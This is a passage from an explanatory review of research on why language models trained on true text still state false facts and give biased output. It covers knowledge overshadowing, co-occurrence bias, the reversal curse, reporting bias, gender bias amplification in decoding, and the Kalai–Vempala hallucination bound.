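The popularity result also helps to distinguish overshadowing from rarity. Each set in the data had one rare statement and between 2 and 100 common ones, so the rare statement appeared just as often at 100:1 as at 2:1, but it had more competition. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even a fact that is not rare can be overshadowed by a more popular one. By this reasoning, a fact with 1,000 mentions could be at risk if a similar one has 100,000.

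The researchers then tested whether the law held for ordinary language by fine-tuning existing models (training them further) on invented facts, such as the time or place of an event. The law fitted to random tokens predicted the new hallucination rates with an average relative error of 8%. For example, it might predict a rate of 54% when the real rate was 50%. This is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on meaningless tokens, but the researchers still controlled the popularity ratios. They write that nobody can yet measure the popularity of real-world knowledge precisely.

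The researchers' evidence from models in public use consists of individual cases, which show that the error occurs but not how often. When they told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to put a dead cat in Schrödinger's box and asked how likely it was to be alive, it correctly answered 0%. When they also listed the other contents of the box, it answered 50%, the usual answer for a cat that starts out alive. The longer description made "dead" a smaller part of the prompt, as in the experiments on length. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, Olmo-7B answered Albert Einstein.

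### CoDA, a remedy at the time of writing

Zhang and colleagues also proposed CoDA (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge), a way to reduce overshadowing by changing how the program chooses the next word, without retraining the network. CoDA hides one token of the prompt at a time and compares the network's predictions with and without it. If the comparison suggests that the token has too little effect, CoDA raises the probability of the words that the token makes more likely.

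Suppose that the network, asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, gives "Bengio" a probability of 0.30 and the name of an African researcher 0.10. With "African" hidden, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.02. CoDA scores each candidate by

log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt with the token hidden)

"Bengio" scores log(0.30/0.40) = −0.29 and the African researcher's name scores log(0.10/0.02) = 1.61, so CoDA chooses the African researcher. To keep out nonsense, CoDA excludes words that are less than 1% as likely as the most likely word. Words that are plausible only with the full prompt get a slightly different score.

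Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on two models with about seven billion weights each. They highlight the largest gain over greedy decoding on each of three sets of tests, measured in percentage points of correct answers.

| Test | Model | Greedy decoding | CoDA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing, random tokens | Mistral 7B | 21.6% | 49.5% | 27.9 |
| MemoTrap, proverbs | Llama 2 7B | 28.8% | 41.9% | 13.1 |
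| NQ-Swap | Llama 2 7B | 8.5% | 26.8% | 18.3 |

These are large improvements, but the models still got more than half of the answers wrong. MemoTrap asks the model to end a familiar proverb with an unusual word, such as "thoughts" after "Actions speak louder than". NQ-Swap replaces the answer in a passage with another name and counts the new name as correct, even if it is false. Both tests measure whether a model follows its prompt when the prompt conflicts with a memorised pattern, which is only part of getting facts right. CoDA made little difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. For example, on MMLU, a set of exam questions, Llama 2 7B scored 41.2% with CoDA and 42.7% without it.

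### Do larger models overshadow more?

The law's third part, that larger models mix up facts more often, is surprising because larger models usually make fewer factual errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger network compresses its training data better, and so merges rare cases into common ones more readily.

Limited storage capacity cannot explain this result. At two bits per weight, a network with 2.8 billion weights could store 5.6 billion bits. The artificial training text had at most about 20 million tokens. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 16 bits, so the text contained at most about 310 million bits. The network had enough capacity to memorise all of it but still confused the cases. Overshadowing in this experiment must therefore come from how networks learn and generalise, rather than from the crowding that Smith and colleagues describe.

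In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) later trained networks with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights on similar artificial data and measured R after every epoch, or complete pass through the data. The larger networks began to overshadow earlier but recovered sooner. They could therefore look worse than the smaller networks if measured early in training and better if measured later.

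Huang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall of R to the share of the loss that comes from rare statements. With five common statements for each rare one, most of the loss at first comes from the common ones, so training mainly improves the network's predictions on those. R rises to nearly 100% because the network applies the common answer everywhere. Once the network knows the common statements, their loss is small, and the rare statements make up a growing share of the total. Training then corrects the network's errors on the rare statements, and R falls. Larger networks go through both stages faster. More data slows the recovery because there are more rare statements to learn.

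This does not fully settle the disagreement, since Zhang and colleagues say they trained until the networks converged. But their largest models came from different families than the smaller ones, which also weakens their comparison because size was not the only difference.

In the reference test by Smith and colleagues, larger models recalled real publications better. That test did not measure R, and a model could make fewer errors overall while a larger share of its remaining errors came from overshadowing. The evidence supports the claim that larger networks pick up the common pattern faster, and that whether they then learn the exceptions depends on how much training those exceptions get. It does not show that overshadowing generally increases with model size.

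### Popular and closely associated answers

If common facts displace rare ones, a model's wrong answers should tend to be better known than the right ones, or more closely associated with the subject of the question. In 2023, Kang and Choi described this as co-occurrence bias, in which a model may choose a word that often appears with the subject over the correct answer. For example, it might name Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two names often appear together.

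Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, studied such errors on a larger scale by asking models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and its co-occurrence with the subject of the question by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. Depending on the topic, about 40 to 70% of the wrong answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT, were more popular than the right ones, and about 20 to 40% co-occurred with the subject more often than the right ones did.

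The popularity figures need a baseline. If wrong answers were no more popular than right ones in general, about half of them would still be more popular than the right answer to their own question. A share of 40% is therefore no evidence of a preference for popular answers, while 70% is. The medians also differ by topic:

| Question | Popularity of the right answer | Popularity of the wrong answer given |
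|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 21 | 5 |
| Performer of a song | 31.5 | 39 |
| Birthplace of a player | 75 | 186 |

When GPT-3.5 gave wrong answers about birthplaces, the subject on which it was least accurate, it tended to name the same big cities repeatedly, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. When it was wrong about films, it typically named an obscure person. Popularity therefore explains some kinds of error much better than others. Ni and colleagues suggest that models fall back on popular answers most when they have learned least about a subject.

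Co-occurrence is more clearly connected with confidence, which Ni and colleagues measured as the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its answer. Among GPT-3.5's wrong answers, those that co-occurred more often with the subject tended to have higher confidence, with a correlation of 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. Birthplaces showed almost no correlation, perhaps because few articles mention both a player and the city in question. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the correlations for films and songs were no weaker at 32 billion weights than at 7 billion.

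All these counts come from Wikipedia because the developers had not published the models' training text. They are a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for counts from that text.

### Triggers and misleading clues

Co-occurrence counts treat a question as a single subject, but a few scattered words can be enough to produce a false answer. Sun and colleagues call such a set of words a subsequence. The words must stay in order but don't have to be next to each other. They define the association between a subsequence s in the prompt and a subsequence o in the output as

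Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o in output | s in prompt) / P(o in output)]

A positive value means that s makes o more likely. If some words are more strongly associated with a false answer than others are with the right one, the model tends to give the false answer.

To find these triggers, Sun and colleagues repeatedly replaced parts of prompts that had led to false output with other words, then looked for the words whose presence best predicted the same false output. In one case, they gave GPT-4o a link to a scientific paper and asked for a summary. GPT-4o instead described a far more famous paper, the one that introduced Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. Parts of the web address were enough to make GPT-4o bring up the Adam paper again, even when the rest of the prompt was random words.

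Across seven types of task, keeping half of the original prompt reproduced the false output in 46.5% of cases for a 70-billion-weight Llama model and 42.5% for Olmo-7B. Standard methods for finding the influential words reached at most 19.8% and 27.5%, respectively. The larger model therefore depended on trigger words in the prompt at least as much as the smaller one.

Olmo-7B's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could also search it for the associations. For each trigger, they calculated the share of documents containing it that also contained the false output. The higher this share, the more reliably the trigger tended to reproduce the error in the model (a correlation of 0.72). A document can contain both without saying anything false, as when an accurate article mentions a famous paper and a similar web address without connecting them.

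An analysis of a simplified transformer suggests why common associations prevail over rarer ones. How strongly training corrects an association depends on how often its trigger occurs, multiplied by how far the model's prediction is from the frequency in the text. If two associations are equally wrong but one trigger is 100 times as common, the correction for the more common one can be up to 100 times as strong.

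A clue that is usually right can also mislead a network. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer, and trained networks on accurate descriptions of half of them. With an adjustable probability ρ, a person had the attribute assigned to their surname, and otherwise the attribute was random. At ρ = 0.9, the surname correctly predicts the attribute for about nine people in ten.

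The networks recalled fewer facts correctly about people in their training text when a regularity in that text was stronger, even though they had read 50 descriptions of each person. They were also less likely to answer "I don't know" about people who weren't in the text, despite being trained to do so. Networks with a billion weights did no better than those with 100 million. Every description was accurate, so the errors came from the regularity, which had exceptions. Wang and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical model, in which any learner that generalises well picks up such a regularity. A learner that only memorises avoids it, but can predict almost nothing about new cases.

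In a test for the same effect, GPT-5 and other models answered short factual questions. The models were more confident, and more consistent over ten attempts, when their answer and the subject of the question often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. This was also true of their wrong answers. The link to misleading clues is less certain here than in the experiment with surnames, because frequent co-occurrence is often a good reason to be confident.

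### Facts learned in one direction

A network can also fail to use a true sentence when a question reverses the order of its parts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues, who first published this result in 2023, called it the reversal curse. They fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could then say who Uriah Hawthorne was, but not who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. For the reversed question, they gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

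The loss explains much of this. When a network reads the sentence about Hawthorne, training raises the probability of "*Abyssal Melodies*" after his name. The title doesn't come before his name in that sentence, so the loss doesn't include predicting "Uriah Hawthorne" from the title. The two statements are logically equivalent, but a program that predicts text from left to right has to learn them separately. Sun and colleagues likewise attribute the curse to associations that run in only one direction.

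Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. Web pages about Tom Cruise may mention that his mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but few texts start with her and go on to her son. Researchers repeated the test on newer models in 2026.

Models can usually work out that B is A when the prompt contains "A is B", so the failure is in recall rather than logic. When a model has to answer from its weights and has learned the association only in the other direction, the right name has no advantage over other names, and the model may give a more common one instead.

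### Errors that lead to further errors

A language model uses what it has already written, true or false, as part of the context for predicting the next word. If a model trained on true text has just written "Paris is in Italy, and before the euro people there paid in", the next word is likely to be "lire". In true text, passages that place a city in Italy go on to describe Italian things, so the model does the same. It has correctly learned the connection between Italy and the lira, but after the first error, that connection leads it to write a second falsehood.

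*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) examines questions that models tended to answer in the first word and justify afterwards. Asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 said that it was not and gave 13 and 745 as its factors. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false justifications as wrong when shown them separately, and ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own. The models often had enough knowledge to reject a false claim, but they produced it anyway when it supported an answer they had already given. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the first word no longer fixes the result, although a mistake in an early step can still cause mistakes in later ones.

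A model can give a false answer even when the text it was given is true. Sun and colleagues gave Olmo-7B a passage about a successful singer, born in New York, whose first name starts with "El". A correct answer would be Elvis Crespo, but the model tended towards Elton John, who was born in England. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" even more likely, because he wrote songs for that film.

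## How can true text make a model's output biased?

A model trained on true text can also give a slanted picture without writing a false sentence. This can happen in three ways. Writers choose what to mention, so frequencies in accurate text differ from those in the world. A model can apply a frequency that is right for a group to one member of that group. Learning or decoding can turn a majority in the text into a larger majority in the output.

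### What writers leave out

Most sheep are white, but people rarely mention it in writing. The blog post *language bias and black sheep* (2016) reports that "black sheep" outnumbers "white sheep" by about 25 to 1 in English, 12 to 1 in German and 3 to 1 in French. In Korean, "white sheep" is more common, by 1.5 to 1. The English texts may say nothing false about sheep, since many refer to films and others use "black sheep" to mean the disgrace of a family. But a model that chose between the two colours using the English counts alone would write "black" 96% of the time.

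This gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them is called reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured it with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurs about four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". For accidents, they could compare the text with official figures for the United States in 2006:

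| Vehicle | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions of crashes in the text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because web pages also mention crashes from other years and countries. Even so, plane crashes appear in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely as a plane to crash per mile.

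Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons why true text can misrepresent how common things are. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more, so people mention that a pencil is blue or that a man has one leg, but not that a pencil is yellow or that a man has two legs. People also prefer to write about what interests them, so they write more about murder than about breathing. A program that treats its sources as representative can therefore draw false conclusions. Cyc, a large hand-built database of general knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its records from that time was.

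Text contains indirect clues about what is normal. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people usually have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A model that generalises could pick up such clues. In a comment on the blog post, Adam Kalai reported that word vectors trained on Google News placed "sheep" closer to "white" than to "black".

Early neural language models did not reliably correct for the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) estimated from published statistics how often people do various things in a lifetime. It compared these figures with word counts and with the scores that three models gave to verbs after phrases such as "The person is". The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q),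 where p is an action's real share of all actions and q is its estimated share. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical. It was 2.94 for the word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, so all three models matched the real shares less closely than the word counts did.

The models did better than the counts on some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but they exaggerated rare ones. BERT's most likely word after "The person is" was "killed". Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT overestimated how common dying is because it had learned from Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. GPT-2 continued a story in which a man turned on a faucet, and in one version his blood sprayed everywhere.

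Newer, larger models have overcome part of the problem. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models including GPT-3 and PaLM for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome reporting bias that shows up in neighbouring words, as in "black sheep".

*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models distinguished likely events from unlikely ones less well than possible events from impossible ones, and named reporting bias as a possible cause. Newspapers report an unusual event, such as a man biting a dog, more readily than a common one, such as a dog biting a man, so both appear in text, but nobody reports an impossible event, such as a stone biting a dog.

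Selection also affects how text represents people. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, though every one of those biographies could be accurate. Thaler and colleagues also counted male and female words for 220 occupations in sentences from Dolma, the public training text of the model OLMo 7B. Female words were more frequent for only 28 occupations, and for most occupations women's share of the text was smaller than their share of the American workforce.

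### From a group to one person

Suppose selection were not a problem, and women were 88% of nurses both in a country and in the training text. A model that samples would then continue "The nurse said that" with "she" 88% of the time, which matches the population. But that percentage doesn't determine the gender of any particular nurse. If a user asks for a summary of a report about a real nurse that doesn't mention gender, "she" will be wrong for 12% of nurses. If the nurse is fictional, "she" can't be false, but a thousand such stories can still be biased as a group.

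Using group frequencies is even riskier when a trait is typical of a group only in comparison with another group. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) measures how representative a trait is by dividing its share in one group by its share in another. If 2% of one group and 0.5% of another have a criminal record, the ratio is 4, so the trait distinguishes the groups, but 98% of the first group have no record. A model that relied on this true difference to describe a member of the first group as a criminal would nearly always be wrong.

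Researchers first measured such associations in word embeddings, which give each word a single vector learned from its contexts. They checked, for example, whether "nurse" was closer to female words or male ones. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) found that embeddings of web text contained many of the associations psychologists had found in people, from the pleasantness of flowers to attitudes about race (*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*). Caliskan told Popular Science that they also compared 50 occupation names with 2015 American labour statistics (*Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*). They concluded that text contains "accurate imprints of our historic biases".

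Later studies also found a link between gender associations in word embeddings and employment. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found a correlation of 0.57 between the gender associations of 62 occupations and the proportions of men and women doing those jobs in Britain. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared embeddings trained on text from different decades and found that the associations changed with women's share of each occupation.

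An embedding that reflects employment figures can still lead to unfair results for individuals. In an example from Kalai and his co-authors, retold in the blog post about black sheep, two web pages about computer science are identical except that one mentions "John" and the other "Mary". If a search engine uses embeddings in which "John" is closer to "computer science" than "Mary" is, it ranks the page that mentions John higher. The embedding may reflect a real difference in how many men and women work in the field, but that difference doesn't affect which page is more useful.

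Large language models turn such associations into descriptions of people. In Wang and colleagues' study of invented profiles, Llama 3.1 70B described 44% of men but only 10% of women as software engineers. When the prompt specified an ethnic group, it described 74% of Black people and 74% of Hispanic people as teachers, but only 2% of white people. Far fewer than three quarters of any ethnic group are teachers, so these defaults do not reflect real frequencies either.

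More recent models don't always favour men. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four versions of the seven-billion-weight OLMo 3 to write short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender. They used another model to classify each character's gender. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, women made up a larger share of OLMo 3's characters than of workers in American labour statistics for 2025.

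Post-training increased this tendency. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning on examples, 2.77 times after training on preferences, and 3.14 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning. At 3.14 times the odds, an occupation with 50% female characters in the base model's stories would rise to 76%, and one with 5% to 14%. The order of the occupations stayed much the same, with carpenters and mechanics the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely.

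The training examples don't explain the change. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and they mostly linked occupations to men. Part of the first increase could come from the prompts, which had to be worded differently for the base model. The differences between the later stages are also small compared with their margins of error. Still, the results show that a model's defaults can overrepresent women relative to the workforce, the opposite of the usual expectation, while stereotypes about which jobs are more female remain.

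A model may give the right frequency when asked but fail to reproduce it when writing. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They put the same questions to eight models, including GPT-5.1, and separately asked the models for films, podcasts and other media about someone doing each task. On direct questions, the five general-purpose models' answers had an average correlation of 0.81 with the survey. Characters in the generated media were on average 0.72 points more male than the direct answers implied, on a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female). The shift was statistically significant for six of the eight models.

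The male shift was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller when Kazemi and colleagues asked in English about countries other than the United States. The shift brought the share of male characters close to the 75% found in studies of film and television. This fits the idea that models imitate the kind of text they are writing, and that film-makers select their characters as journalists select their news. But the models generated the media at a temperature of 0.3, which exaggerates any majority they have learned, so the low temperature could also have contributed to the shift.

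### When output exaggerates the text

Decoding can amplify a majority even if the model has learned the frequencies in its text perfectly. If 70% of the true sentences about an occupation use "he" and 30% use "she", a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, from 2.33:1 to 5.44:1. The size of the distortion depends on the initial split:

| Share of "he" in the text | Sampling, temperature 1 | Sampling, temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
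|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

Greedy decoding distorts most when the text is nearly balanced, because it turns a majority of two percentage points into unanimity.

The classic measurement of amplification comes from programs that label images, not from language models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, define the bias of an activity towards men as

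b = c(activity, man) / [c(activity, man) + c(activity, woman)]

where c counts the images with that combination. They calculated b for the training images and again for the program's labels on new images, and took the difference as amplification. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training images but only 16% in the program's labels. For serving, men's share fell from 40% to 12%. Tuning an instrument or engine, which was 88% male in training, became 100% male. On average, activities moved 5 percentage points further towards the gender that was already in the majority, and those with a majority above 70% moved 7.2 points.

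Zhao and colleagues explain that a program trained only for accuracy learns to predict the majority in a simple two-way choice, because mistakes about the minority lower its accuracy only slightly. In harder tasks the image provides some evidence, so amplification is only partial. Suppose half of the cooking images show clearly whether the cook is a man or a woman and the other half don't, with men making up 33% of each half. A program that is right about the clear images and answers "woman" for all the others will label 16.5% of the cooks as men. This example is invented, but it shows how a program could get the 16% that Zhao and colleagues measured even if its training images showed no hostility to male cooks.

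Decoding is only one possible source of amplification in language models. Thaler and colleagues measured the shares of men and women in each occupation. The larger share averaged 75% in Dolma and 85% in the output of the OLMo 7B base model. Women's share fell by about 7 percentage points for engineering and construction jobs but rose by almost 3 for cleaning jobs. Decoding settings and types of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share, so most of the change probably happened during learning. One possible mechanism is that networks give common words too much probability, as Michaelov and colleagues found, which would favor "he" if it was the more common pronoun in the text.

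However, some of the apparent amplification could come from a difference in method. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in individual sentences of the training text, but classified each output as a whole and discarded those that mentioned both genders. The two post-trained versions of the model again shifted in the opposite direction. In engineering jobs, women's share was 21 percentage points higher than in the training text for one version and 51 points higher for the other.

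Another way to isolate decoding is to compare a model's probabilities with what it writes. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Gets Unmasked?* for diffusion language models, a less common type that starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in no fixed order. One such model, LLaDA, gave a 66% probability to a story's manager being a woman, but with its default settings, only 21% of the managers in its stories were women.

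Two features of the default procedure contributed to the bias. At each step, LLaDA draws a word for every blank but keeps only the most probable ones, so it is more likely to discard a minority word and draw again. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds in favour of the majority by about 2.3, enough to turn a 40% option into a 22% one. The procedure also fills in the easiest words first, and these tended to suggest a male character before any pronoun appeared, so a female majority could become a male one. For occupations where the model's probabilities for men and women were balanced, the share of men in its stories rose from 55% when it filled in one word per step to 80% when it wrote faster by filling in four.

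For comparison, Che and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right like most chatbots. Switching from ordinary sampling to greedy decoding raised the share of women in its stories only from 78.6% to 81.7%. This small change doesn't rule out amplification, because an average over many occupations can hide it. If one occupation goes from 80% women to 100% and another from 20% to 0%, the average stays at 50%.

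Some associations in a model's output may not come from its corpus. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes, and found that 65.6% of its significant associations with demographic groups contradicted those in the notes. The figure was 80% for Black patients. The audit concludes that the model mostly generated these biases rather than inheriting them. But ClinicalBERT's developers started from a model already trained on other text, so the associations could have come from that text.

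### Is a model that matches real frequencies biased?

On one view, a model that matches real frequencies is accurate, and calling it biased blames the model for a fact about the world. If most carpenters are men, a model that usually writes about male carpenters has learned something true. The 2016 blog post summarises a common reaction to attempts to remove gender associations from embeddings, which is that the biases are in the data for a reason and removing them removes information. This position is reasonable for some uses. A model that assigned equal probability to male and female carpenters would predict new text less well and would be wrong about the workforce.

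Critics of the claim that a biased model only describes reality reply that text can differ from the population it describes, which evidence can settle case by case. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) uses age as a test because it has an objective value. According to the US Census, women in the workforce are not systematically younger than men, but online media represent them as younger across occupations. Dylan Walsh, writing for the University of California, reports that the study covered 1.4 million images and videos, and that ChatGPT made women 1.6 years younger than men in nearly 40,000 invented résumés. ChatGPT also rated older men as better qualified. In this case the model is not just describing reality, because the age difference it reproduces doesn't exist in the workforce.

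Embeddings that track employment, on the other hand, show that some associations do have a factual basis. Even then, a model can exaggerate. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* tests for this with a formula from the economics of stereotypes, in which the believed average of group A is

(1 + γ) × (true average of A) − γ × (true average of B)

If γ is 0, the belief is accurate. Suppose supporters of two parties average 6 and 4 on a ten-point scale of opinion. With γ = 0.5, the believed averages are 7 and 3. The belief is right about which party averages higher, but it doubles the gap from 2 points to 4. The formula separates the true difference from what someone has added to it.

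Not every model error fits this pattern. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's and models' judgements about what others would think. People exaggerated real differences between groups, whereas the models' stereotypes did not track the real differences. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) also argues that models do more than mirror their data. It cites studies in which the effects were larger in models than in the training text or the people who wrote it, and it argues that cleaner data would not be enough. OLMo 3's results complicate any general claim of this kind, because its departures from the actual gender balance of the workforce mostly favoured women.

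Amplified output is the easiest case to judge. If men make up 70% of both the workforce and the people in the text, but 100% of the people in the output, the model is inaccurate by either standard, and the extra 30 points can't be defended as realistic. Measuring that excess doesn't require deciding what the share of men should be.

The harder disagreement is about individuals. Suppose again that 88% of nurses are women, and a model must refer to real nurses whose gender it has not been told. Four rules would lead to different errors:

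| Rule | Wrong about nurses overall | Wrong about women | Wrong about men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write "she" | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| Write "she" 88% of the time | 21% | 12% | 88% |
| Write "she" half of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Avoid gendered words | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Among the rules that use a pronoun, the most accurate one makes all its errors about the minority, as greedy decoding did with Paris. Treating men and women equally loses the most accuracy. Every number in the table can come from evidence, but deciding how much an error about a man should count against several errors about women is a moral judgement. It may depend on the use, since a wrong pronoun in a summary is easier to correct than a low ranking in a job search.

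Avoiding gendered words solves the problem when a model writes about real nurses, but not when a user wants a story with a nurse as a character. A writer of realistic fiction may want 88% of fictional nurses to be women, and a publisher of children's books may want half. Gadhia and colleagues therefore use the labour statistics as a reference point, not as a target for models to match. A model's output can also affect the frequencies that people later measure. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes hiring experiments in which people copied the racial preferences of a moderately biased model almost exactly. If employers did the same, the model's bias would show up in later employment figures, and a new model that matched those figures would be accurate but would repeat the bias.

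## Why does fitting true text well lead a model to state false facts?

Overshadowing affects facts that the training text contains. But a model that imitates true text also writes about people and events that its corpus never mentioned. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how often such statements should be false.

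### Estimating what a corpus lacks

The statistician I. J. Good published the underlying method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Katz's back-off models use it to reserve probability for new word sequences. To see why it works, suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only one of their species in the catch. A butterfly picked at random from the 1,000 then has a 20% chance of belonging to a species not found among the other 999. Comparing the next butterfly caught with 1,000 others instead of 999 hardly changes this, so it also has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

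The missing mass is the probability that the next observation will be something not yet observed. The Good–Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ (number of items observed exactly once) / (number of observations)

The estimate works whether or not the species are equally common. If species i has probability pᵢ, the share of single catches among N butterflies is on average Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, and the missing mass is on average Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. These averages differ by at most 1/N. The error in a particular sample can be larger, but according to a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues cite, there is a 99% probability that the estimate is within 19 percentage points of the truth for 1,000 observations, and the same probability that it is within 0.6 points for a million.

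Suppose a corpus contains a million true statements about people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern people whose birthday it gives only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. About 20% of further true statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the corpus never gave. A model that imitates the source writes about such people equally often, but it can only guess their birthdays, so it is right about once in 365 attempts. Its overall rate of false birthdays is about 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

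The errors in this calculation are about people the corpus missed. The 200,000 people mentioned once are used only to indicate how many others were missed, and a model could memorise all 200,000 of their birthdays.

The singleton rate is also a share of statements, not of people. If the other 800,000 statements cover 100,000 people, with eight statements each, two thirds of the people in the corpus are singletons, but the singleton rate is still 20%. Repeated mentions of famous people lower the rate, which is correct because new text from the same source will also mention those people often.

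### The theorem of Kalai and Vempala

A model that predicts text well can still produce false statements when it is used to write. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but if a program used the same probabilities to write such sentences from scratch, nearly all of them would be false.

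They call a piece of information like this a factoid, which may be true or false. In their model, each training document contains at most one factoid, every factoid in the training text is true, and the documents are independent draws from a fixed source. The language model writes without a prompt. False factoids far outnumber true ones, and the training text gives no clue as to which of the unseen ones are true. The simplest version of their theorem then holds for any learning method, with a probability of at least 99%:

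rate of false output ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids / false factoids) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in true text. If half of all posts about lunches described a lunch that no other post mentioned, a calibrated model would get about half of its own lunch reports wrong.

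The third term limits where this version is useful. With a thousand foods and a thousand restaurants, each lunch has a million possible descriptions, and the term is a negligible 0.03 percentage points. A birthday has only 364 false alternatives, so the term is 300/364, or 82 points, and with a singleton rate of 20% the theorem would guarantee nothing. A 2025 theorem by Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors replaces this term with a far smaller one, and also covers prompts and "I don't know" as an answer.

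### From writing statements to recognising them

The later proof compares writing with the easier task from the trigram example, telling valid statements from errors, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements come from the source of true text, which has probability distribution p. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E, the set of all plausible errors. V is the set of valid statements, and |V| and |E| are the sizes of the two sets.

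Any language model can take this test. If p̂(x) is the probability that it gives to statement x, it accepts x when

p̂(x) > 1/|E|

and otherwise rejects it. The threshold is the probability that each error would have if someone wrote only errors and chose among them at random. Let err_iiv be the share of test statements that the model classifies wrongly, and err the probability that it writes an error when it generates text. Then

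err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)| and A is the set of statements that the model accepts. In words, δ is the gap between how often the model writes statements from A and how often they occur in true text.

The proof treats the statements above and below the threshold separately.

Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the errors it accepts as valid. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepting k of them adds k/(2|E|) to err_iiv. The model gives each of these k errors a probability above 1/|E|, so its probability of writing one of them is at least k/|E|, which is twice what they add to err_iiv.

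Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid statements it rejects. If B is the set of all rejected statements, true text falls in B with probability p(B), which adds p(B)/2 to err_iiv. The model writes statements from B with probability p̂(B), which is at least p(B) − δ. Some of these statements are valid, but there are at most |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. The rest are errors, so the model writes errors from B with probability at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ.

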